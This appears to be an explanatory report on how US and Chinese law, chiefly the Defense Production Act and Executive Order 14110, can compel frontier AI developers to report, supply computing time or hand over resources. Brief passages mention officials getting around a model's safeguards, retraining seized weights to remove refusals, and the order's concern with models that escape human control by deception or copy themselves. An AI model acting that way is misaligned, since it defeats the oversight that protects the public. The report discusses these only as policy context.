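# Legal powers that compel private AI companies to serve the state: the United States and China

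## What does it mean to compel an AI company to serve the state?

Many governments have the legal power to order private companies to supply goods, hand over information or do work that officials consider necessary for national security. The main American law of this kind, the Defense Production Act (DPA), dates from 1950. The government used it during the Korean War to allocate aluminum and copper between military and civilian production (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Later presidents used it to obtain vaccines, test kits and, in 2022, baby formula. China also has laws that require companies to help the state.

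These powers now matter to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American examples, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese ones. Compulsion means a legal order that such a company must obey or be punished. Much of what governments get from AI companies is not compelled.

### Five ways to get a company's help

A government that wants to use an AI model can sign an ordinary contract. The company may refuse or set terms, which usually include a usage policy that says what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon entered such a contract voluntarily. It ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon at first agreed to both limits.

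Governments are also very large customers and can use their buying power to pressure companies. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, so a supplier with a stricter usage policy had to choose between keeping that policy and keeping the department as a customer. A harsher measure is the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which excludes its products from covered federal work. According to the legal-analysis site Lawfare, the administration turned to this measure against Anthropic in February 2026, along with a government-wide ban. Procurement pressure can cost a company a great deal of money, but it falls short of compulsion because a company that refuses breaks no law and keeps control of its product.

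A demand for information counts as compulsion, even though the company can still build and sell whatever it likes. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI companies report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that, while in force, the order was the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. President Trump revoked it at the start of his second term.

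An order to supply or to work goes further than a reporting requirement. In its lighter form, the company must serve the government before other customers with something it already sells. In its heavier form, the company must accept a contract it does not want or deliver on the government's terms. Rozenshtein calls the step from Biden's reporting rules to this kind of order "an enormous escalation". The heavier form has little precedent, even outside AI. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe or to dictate its terms of service.

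Outright ownership is the remaining way, and it fits the definition of compulsion awkwardly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes several routes to a national AI project, including nationalizing the existing developers and forming a public-private partnership. If a government seizes a company against its owners' will, the seizure is compulsion. Afterwards the state gives instructions as the owner, and no independent management remains to refuse them. Buying shares from a willing seller is just a contract, though the buyer may gain a say in how the company behaves. Part-ownership of this sort is already an issue in American defense policy. In June 2026 a Senate panel sought guardrails on the Pentagon's equity stakes in private companies and a board to oversee them (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

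Whether something counts as compulsion depends on what happens when the company refuses. By this test, demands for information and orders to supply or work are compulsion, while contracts and procurement pressure are not. Ownership is compulsion only if the state takes the company by force of law.

Some binding orders pass this test but do not require a company to serve the state. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic lost sales because it had to withhold the models from some customers, but it did not have to do anything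 for the government.

Threats also complicate this classification. At a single meeting in February 2026, officials threatened Anthropic with both a supply-chain risk designation and a DPA order, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). If the company had given in, the result would have looked on paper like an ordinary contract. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. If that is right, counting formal orders will understate the effect of compulsory powers, and it is hard to see how an outsider could measure the rest.

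### What a frontier developer has that a state may want

A state might most obviously demand access to a company's model. An intelligence agency that wants to sift through a million intercepted messages needs an account, enough computing capacity to run the job, and a usage policy that does not forbid it. The company keeps the model on its own systems, or on systems it has approved, and may be able to see some of what the agency is doing.

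Model weights are much more valuable to a state. They are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to users. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the company's knowledge. They can also train it further, so a defense ministry that held the weights could try to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests for help with targeting. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on their weights but not to hand them over.

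A government might also demand computing capacity, meaning the data centers full of specialized chips on which developers train and run their models. It might reserve a company's data center for a military project and make the company's civilian work wait. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers an extreme case. The DPA lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and a government that used this power to monopolize the necessary computers could in effect ban frontier training outside its own project without nationalizing any company. This is a reading of a broad statute that no court has tested on AI, but it shows why the difference between ordering a company and owning it can matter less in practice than in law.

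Staff are harder to requisition than machines. A government that wants a model retrained for military use will probably need the engineers who first trained it, since much of what they know is not written down. The DPA provides for a pool of industry executives whom the government can call into service, but they are volunteers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. An order to a company may therefore fail if its employees leave.

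A state may also want a developer's security findings. If a company's model discovered an unknown flaw in a popular web browser, the company would normally warn the browser's maker so that it could fix the flaw. An intelligence service might prefer to be told first, so that it could spend some weeks using the flaw to break into computers before it was fixed.

Finally, a state may want a company to stay silent about what it does for the state. An agency that uses a model to track foreign diplomats will not want the company's staff to tell the public or the diplomats' government. Staying silent takes a company almost no effort. It also protects the state's other demands, because outsiders cannot object to a transfer of weights, for example, if they have not heard about it.

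### Why refusal and disclosure matter to an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrict the most powerful AI systems or require developers to test them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to measure how much a new frontier model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. States would sign such an agreement, but private companies do most of the AI training, so each state would have to make its own companies follow the rules.

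The familiar way to discourage a company from breaking a rule is a corporate deterrent, meaning a penalty or risk that falls on the company. A regulator may fine it, people it has harmed may sue it, and an employee may tell a journalist or an inspector what it did. These deterrents work by influencing a choice. Managers tempted by a forbidden training run weigh the gain against the size of the fine and the chance of being caught, and may decide against it. But if their own government orders the run, they may be prosecuted for refusing, and any fine for going ahead would have to come from the government that gave the order. The deterrent is still law, but the managers have little choice left for it to influence.

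The threat of exposure might remain where the threat of fines does not, since one employee with a conscience can be enough to reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues describe six methods of verifying an agreement. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with personnel, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware until there is substantial progress in research and infrastructure, whereas the methods that rely on people could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on staff who are able and willing to talk. Baker and colleagues caution that the effectiveness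 of whistleblower programs is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

People who speak out risk retaliation even when no state secret is involved. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it examined suffered retaliation, while only 13% had sought anonymity. Because the cases cover only people who came forward, they cannot show how many others kept quiet for fear of the consequences, so if anything they make whistleblowing look easier than it is. The paper still describes an international program as promising, because a country is less likely to cheat when it is more likely to be caught.

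Some proposals for international AI agreements try to protect company employees who report violations. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would void any contract term, such as a non-disclosure agreement, that limits protected disclosures. This would help an engineer whose employer threatens to sue, but it may not help one whose government threatens prison, because a secrecy duty imposed by statute is not a contract term. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does more to address threats from a government, by proposing guarantees of asylum and reporting channels meant to withstand intense state surveillance. Both papers' protections depend on someone in the company knowing that a government order breaks the agreement and being able to report it before the authorities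 intervene.

### The powers, and five questions to ask of them

In the United States, the main law is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other orders when national defense requires it. Most of its authorities were due to lapse on September 30, 2026. Congress extended them to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026) in a funding measure that became law on September 2.

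China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep its secrets. Its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to draw on civilian personnel, goods and facilities when it mobilizes for defense. China also has a national strategy, called military-civil fusion, for combining civilian and military technology, industry and personnel, though no single statute underlies it.

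Laws this different are difficult to compare by their wording alone. Five questions make it easier:

1. Who may give the order? A power that belongs to a president, who must answer for its use, is easier to keep an eye on than one that any officer of a security service can exercise.
2. What may the order demand? A duty to fill in a report every few months has little in common with a duty to surrender model weights, even if the same statute provides for both.
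3. On what grounds may a company refuse? It might argue that it does not make the thing requested, for instance, or that the order exceeds the law.
4. Who reviews the order, and how quickly? Rozenshtein thinks that an American company would probably comply under protest and at once ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. A ruling that arrives a year after the weights have left the building is not worth much.
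5. May the company speak of the order? Bloomberg Government reported the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic on the day officials made it, and the company could then argue its case in public. Had the threat come with a legal duty of secrecy, the other parties to an AI agreement might have learned of it only from a spy or a leak.

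## What can the Defense Production Act make a company do?

A president can invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) without ordering any company to do anything. Title I lets the president give orders, Title III lets the government lend, buy and subsidize, and Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers. News reports use "invoke" for all of these powers, even though the consequences of refusing differ. A frontier developer can turn down a loan, but its managers may go to prison for ignoring an order.

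Congress passed the Act in September 1950 with seven titles and let four lapse in 1953, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*. One of the four had allowed the government to requisition property, so the present Act contains no general power to seize a company's buildings, machines or goods. But Farber (2026) wrote in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government."

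### Orders under Title I

Section 101 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to perform contracts that promote the national defense ahead of all their other work. The president can also make a company accept such a contract if the president finds it capable of the work.

Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The allocation clause covered only materials and facilities until Congress added services in 1991. That addition makes the clause much easier to apply to a company that mainly sells access to software running on its own computers.

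Section 101 of Title I excludes employment contracts, so a president cannot use it to make an engineer work for the government or stay in a job. The Act does not authorize wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. The government cannot use Title I to make a private company help with chemical or biological weapons unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. Title I has no comparable clause for autonomous weapons or surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out.

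To protect ordinary buyers, the act also requires the president to make two findings before using section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and there must be no other way to meet defense needs for it without disrupting the normal market seriously enough to cause "appreciable hardship". A scheme to decide which American firms may buy advanced chips would require these findings, but an order that moves the Air Force to the front of one company's queue would not.

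The civilian-market limit applies less clearly to computing time than to chips. It protects any "material", which the U.S. Code's *Defense Production* (2023) defines to include products and any services ancillary to their use. A lawyer could argue that renting out a data center is a service in its own right and so falls outside the protection, although it would be odd for Congress to have protected those who buy chips but not those who rent them.

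Title I also forbids hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* bars anyone from accumulating more of it than they reasonably need or stockpiling it for resale above the market price. Willfully breaking any Title I rule or order is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and Congress has not changed these figures since 1950. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on data centers, so the prospect of prison would probably matter more to its managers. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which may matter more in practice because it does not have to wait for a criminal conviction.

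### How a rated order works

Presidents have delegated most of these powers by subject. The Agriculture Department handles food, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services handles medical supplies. The Commerce Department handles industrial resources, which cover most of what is left. It also authorizes other agencies to place orders under its rules, so a rated order to a frontier developer would probably follow the Commerce rules in Title 15, part 700 of the Code of Federal Regulations, even if the customer were the Air Force.

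Those rules apply to "items", which under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* include technical information, processes and services. Computing time clearly qualifies. Model weights might also qualify as technical information, but a developer that has never supplied its weights to anyone could argue that it does not sell the item.

Every rated order carries one of two ratings, DO or DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both unrated and DO orders. A code after the rating identifies the government program, so DO-A1 is a DO order for military aircraft. The order must also include a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature, and a statement that it is a rated order certified for national defense use.

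The company then has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and ten for a DX order. In an emergency, the buyer can shorten the deadline to as little as twelve hours when officials are preparing for an imminent hazard, or six hours when the hazard has already struck. A company that rejects an order must give its reasons.

A company must normally accept an order, but the rules sometimes require it to reject one. It must not accept an order for a delivery date it cannot meet. It must also reject a DO order that would delay a DO or DX order it has already accepted, or a DX order that would delay an earlier DX order. In each case, it must offer the earliest delivery date it can meet.

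A company may choose to reject a rated order if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- it does not supply the item or perform the service;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item itself;
- filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order under the Act.

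The company must treat its customers alike when it uses these grounds, and Commerce may override the grounds in a particular case. Because they come from a regulation rather than the statute, Commerce can also change them without Congress. It would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments first, but an emergency can shorten that process. In December 2026 the Interior Department issued its own rules for energy orders without first proposing them, citing a declared national energy emergency, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

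### An example: the developer with no chips to spare

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips. For June, it has rented 3,000 to a drug company, 2,000 to a bank and 1,000 to an aircraft maker whose contract carries a DO rating. It is using the other 4,000 to train its next model and has never rented them out. In April, the Air Force sends a DO-rated order for 4,000 chips for all of June.

1. The developer checks that the order is complete. If it lacks a proper date, rating, signature or statement, it does not meet the requirements for a rated order.
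2. It has fifteen working days to answer in writing.
3. It cannot answer that it has sold everything. The Code of Federal Regulations rules out conflicts with unrated work as a reason for rejection.
4. It looks for ways to serve everyone, since it has to disturb other customers only if it cannot otherwise meet the June date. Perhaps the bank is willing to wait until July.
5. If nobody is willing, the drug company and the bank must give up 4,000 of their 5,000 chips between them. The rules do not rank unrated customers against one another, so the developer decides how to divide the loss.
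6. The aircraft maker keeps its 1,000 chips, because its order has the same rating and the developer accepted it earlier.
7. The developer accepts, and charges the Air Force no more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order. If it later discovers that it will be late, it must immediately tell the Air Force why and give a new date.

A larger order or a higher rating changes the result. The table assumes that the 4,000 chips used for training stay out of reach.

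| New order for June | Who waits | What the developer must answer |
|---|---|---|
| DO, 4,000 chips | The drug company and the bank, for 4,000 of their 5,000 chips | Accept |
| DO, 6,000 chips | Nobody in June | Reject the June date and offer the earliest date it can meet |
| DX, 6,000 chips | The drug company, the bank and the aircraft maker | Accept |

The hardest question in this example, and perhaps the most important for a real developer, is whether the company can refuse rated orders for its training chips. The company would argue that its training cluster exists only for its own use and that it has filled no outside orders for it in two years. The Air Force could reply that computing time is a single service, which the developer sells every day. If the Air Force is right, the developer could fill even the DO order for 6,000 chips by interrupting its training run. The rules, which seem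 to have been written for manufacturers, do not settle this. If the developer had rented out part of the cluster during those two years, it would have to accept rated orders at least up to the amount it had rented.

The rating also applies down the supply chain. If the developer needs to rent extra chips from a cloud company to fill the government's order, it must put the same rating on its own order. The cloud company must then put that order ahead of its unrated customers' orders. A hospital could lose computing time because of an Air Force order to a firm it has no dealings with.

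The rules also bar the Air Force from asking for more than it needs or for delivery sooner than it needs, and it would need specific authority to use a rating to buy equipment for expanding a plant. A developer that objects can ask Commerce for help with conflicting orders or for a hardship exception, though Commerce also runs the system. A dispute over the developer's usage policy would be harder to settle than one over its schedule, because it and the Air Force would probably disagree about whether a ban on certain uses is one of its regular terms of sale.

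### Allocation

An allocation order lets the government control how a company uses its capacity before anyone has bought anything, whereas a rated order always concerns a particular purchase. The Code of Federal Regulations provides for three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A directive requires it to take or stop an action, and the examples in the rules include halting production of an item and diverting a facility from one purpose to another. An allotment limits how much of a resource a company may use for a particular purpose.

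A set-aside might require a frontier developer to keep a tenth of its chips free for the military. A directive might require it to stop a training run and give the machines to a government project, which would avoid the argument about chips that a company keeps for its own use. The rules do not mention AI, so these examples are interpretations of their general wording. The examples show why the proposal to monopolize computing power described in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* relies on allocation and not on rated orders.

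The president must personally approve the finding behind any allocation that would control a material's general distribution in the civilian market. This is one of the few cases in the system where a department cannot act on delegated authority alone. The Interior Department's new energy rules include the same requirement, Headwaters Wire reported.

### Money under Title III

Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments, and subsidies for companies that will expand the supply of something needed for national defense, but it does not compel any company to act. The government may lend only where private lenders will not lend on reasonable terms, and officials generally must determine that certain conditions exist before they spend.

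Much of the Act's recent use falls under this title. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, of which $10 billion came from the 2021 pandemic relief law. For fiscal year 2027, the Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use the Act to subsidize favored industries by defining national defense ever more broadly. Supporters consider the spending necessary because private investors will not keep a munitions line open between wars.

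A developer that depends on federal money for its data centers will still hesitate to offend the agency that provides it, but this is procurement pressure rather than compulsion.

### Definitions and other powers under Title VII

Title VII defines "national defense", and that definition determines how far the other titles reach. It covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president could therefore seek a rated order for a model that protects the power grid from hackers without claiming any military use. Renewable energy is also a national defense priority by law, as the title of Farber's paper states.

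Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used it for its AI reporting rules. Other parts of the title are less coercive. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with one another, under government supervision, to meet defense needs. Competitors who plan production together normally risk an antitrust case, but this section gives them a defense. The Congressional Research Service (2020) also lists the power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

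### How presidents have used the Act

Priority ratings are routine. The Commerce rules assume that a contract to build a military aircraft will carry one, and most defense contractors presumably want the work anyway. The Anthropic dispute was unusual because the government threatened to use the power against a company that objected to the terms.

The allocation power has been used much less. The main large-scale example is still the Korean War controls on aluminum and copper. Congress also briefly gave the president authority over meat and livestock slaughter, but in 1953 it removed those provisions and restricted control of the civilian market to cases of scarcity and hardship. Later uses are hard to find, and recent presidents have mostly only prepared to allocate.

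The government came closest to reviving broad use of the allocation power during the pandemic. In March 2020 President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the scarcity test, and gave the health secretary authority to control their distribution, including in the civilian market. Another order that month dealt with hoarding. In April the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to hold back exports of certain masks, respirators and gloves. President Biden later gave the health secretary similar authority over the ingredients of infant formula. But both administrations relied heavily on prioritizing vaccine contracts and paying manufacturers to expand, and neither took over the distribution of medical goods in general.

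The June 2026 invocation probably made it possible for arms makers to plan together, but it did not itself order any of them to produce weapons. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that the war with Iran had run down American munitions, including interceptor missiles. In a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, Trump found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Section 708 uses the same phrase for the finding required before voluntary agreements.

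The administration has been more active on energy. In April 2026 it invoked Title III for natural gas and other energy projects. In September an executive order let the Interior and Energy departments each use the Act's energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). In December the Interior Department issued its rules on rated orders and allocation. Those rules prepare the department to give orders but do not themselves direct any particular company to do anything.

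### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the Act is in force but will lapse on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Section 2004 of the stopgap funding law, which passed the Senate 90-6 and the House 370-48, made the latest extension (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The department therefore issued its December energy rules under a law that was still in force.

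Such extensions are normal, but Congress sometimes passes them late. The Act lapsed in October 1990, and Congress revived it only in August 1991, after the Gulf War, backdating the renewal to cover the gap. Congress also missed the end date of September 30, 2025. The extension to January 30, 2026 came only in November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense law then moved the end date to September 30, 2026.

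Four sections have no end date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes:

- Section 104 contains the limits on wage and price controls and on chemical and biological weapons work.
- Section 707 protects companies from some liability for obeying orders.
- Section 708 allows voluntary agreements.
- Section 721 covers the review of foreign takeovers.

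The list includes neither the power to place rated orders nor section 705. However, a 1975 law preserves the president's power to allocate materials and services for energy supplies even if the rest of the Act expires.

Contracts made under the Act would continue after a lapse, and the government could still prosecute offenses committed while the Act was in force. A developer that accepted a rated order on December 10 would still be bound by the contract on December 12, though it is less clear whether the Air Force's order would keep its priority over the bank's.

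### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president invoke Title I only to address a national emergency the president has declared, a declared natural disaster, or a public health emergency.

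The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) supports a narrower reading. The bill puts the emergency requirement in the subsection on the civilian market, next to the test for scarce and critical materials. In the subsection on rated orders, it deletes only the words "or appropriate", so the president would have to consider an order necessary. Read literally, the bill would still allow a rated order to a frontier developer when no emergency was in force. The Congressional Research Service treats the existing scarcity test, too, as a condition on Title I in general. That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which applies the test only to control of the civilian market.

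Even on the broader reading, the president could satisfy the restriction by declaring an emergency, which is one of the three qualifying events. The restriction might at least force the government to explain publicly what the emergency was and how the order addressed it. The time limit looks firmer. Control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market could last no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential.

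The bill would also raise the maximum fine under Title I from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agencies waive or revise their rules to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If the bill's definition of critical technologies covers AI systems, an agency might be able to waive the rules that let a developer reject a rated order.

The bill had no companion in the Senate as of August. In June, House members had also proposed amendments to the annual defense bill. One, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), contained H.R. 7688's changes to Title I. Another, from Representative Palmer of Alabama, would have extended the present Act to 2031 without changing its powers.

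## How was the Act used to make AI developers report their training?

In January 2024, two years before officials threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Commerce Department used a milder part of the Act, section 705, which lets the government demand information. The department sent a survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful AI models. The companies had to answer, but they did not have to sell, build or stop anything.

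### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can require a company to submit reports and keep records, inspect its books, premises and property, and question people under oath. The president has wide discretion over what to ask, but the information must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

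The government has mainly used section 705 for those studies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security picks an industry and surveys its companies on topics such as staff, finances, suppliers and research. It had studied AI once before, in 1994, as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*.

The president must also issue regulations that allow the power to be used only after someone with authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry and the government has made sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. For example, Commerce would have trouble justifying a demand for a developer's safety results if a government testing institute already held them.

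A company that willfully refuses to report can be fined up to $10,000, and a person can go to prison for up to a year. The maximum fine was $1,000 until 1992. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can also ask a federal court to order it to respond, and disobeying that order is contempt of court. A large developer would probably worry more about contempt than the fine, since a court can keep adding to the penalty until the company complies.

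A company has only narrow grounds for refusing. It could argue that a demand has nothing to do with the Act, or that officials skipped the preliminary steps. The Paperwork Reduction Act also protects anyone who ignores a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number, but an agency can easily avoid that mistake.

If a company asks for confidential treatment of its answers under section 705, officials may not disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The section itself does not forbid a company from revealing that it received a demand or from publishing its own answers.

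The power may also outlast most of the Act. The president holds it while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act lapsed on December 11, 2026, officials could claim to hold the power until December 2028. A company might reply that section 705 is one of the sections that expire, or that little of the Act would be left to administer.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

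President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models."

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and works in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users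 from these abilities.

Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on the red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, discover and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through software, or copy itself. This interim rule covered only tests that a company "has conducted". A developer that had never tested whether its model could help people obtain biological weapons had no such results to report, and the order did not clearly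 require it to run the tests.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to tell Commerce where it was and how much computing power it had. This applied to cloud companies that had no models of their own.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. The order relied on a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for those rules.

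### Working out the threshold

Commerce was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report. Until it did, the limits in the order applied. A model had to be reported if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

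A developer can estimate the number of operations before it starts training. Text reaches a model in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much calculation again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

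operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, so the model is reportable. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the limit. Its developer would have to report it only if the training used more than 83 trillion tokens. The limit for biological models is much lower, so one with 20 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens is reportable at 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

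A cluster was reportable if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in common training work, a reportable cluster needs about 100,000 chips. At full speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Training rarely gets near full speed, and at 40% of full speed the same work would take about 29 days.

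A smaller cluster can train a reportable model if it runs longer. Training the trillion-parameter model on 30,000 of these chips at 40% of full speed would take about 116 days. The developer would have to report the model but not the cluster.

Developers can calculate computing power before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A developer that got the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power would have fallen below the interim limits.

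### The survey of January 2024

Commerce issued its survey on January 26, 2024. White House adviser Ben Buchanan said in an interview that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so their results may have been hard to compare.

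Very little is public about the companies' answers. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that major developers and computing providers had answered by September 2024, but it does not say how many. The nearest official figure seems to be Commerce's estimate, published that month in the Federal Register (2024), that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. Commerce also said that all or virtually all models then in use had needed less computing power than the threshold. The early answers were therefore probably mostly about plans and about models below the threshold.

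The confidentiality rule would explain why Commerce published no company's answers, but not why the questions were not published either. Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that the government had released no further details of the requirements and no proposed rule. For several months, outsiders could confirm that the government was compelling AI companies to report, but not what it was asking them.

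### The quarterly rule that Commerce proposed

In September 2024 Commerce proposed replacing the survey, which went to companies that officials had selected, with a permanent system. Every quarter, companies would have to declare, without being asked, any reportable training or cluster planned for the next six months.

Suppose a developer plans to start a reportable training run in August. Its notice due on April 15 must cover everything planned until October 15, so it must report the run about four months ahead. If Commerce sends its questions on April 25, the developer must answer by May 25. It then has 14 days to complete any answer that Commerce finds incomplete, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. It does not need permission to start training. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm every quarter for seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

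The proposal also changed some of the thresholds.

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
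| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some calculations involving zeros, and manufacturers may advertise twice the speed because of it. Excluding it means a cluster needs more chips to reach the reporting threshold. Removing the requirement that a cluster be in a single data center makes the threshold easier to reach, because a developer that connected two buildings with fast enough links would have to add their computing power together.

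The proposal defined training to include later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. But it did not clearly say whether all the stages count as one training run, which could have affected whether a developer passed the limit. For example, a developer that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the main stage and 3 × 10^25 on later ones would pass the limit only if the stages were counted together.

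The proposal gave Commerce more freedom to choose its questions. It listed the three subjects from the order and added a fourth, which covered other information about safety and reliability and anything else that raised national security concerns. Commerce attributed all four to the order, although section 4.2 lists only three. Commerce also said that its questions "may not be limited to" these subjects.

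Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought reporting would be a slight burden, little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. Commerce estimated that it would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies reported. That is more work than Bullock described, but still little for a company that can afford 100,000 chips.

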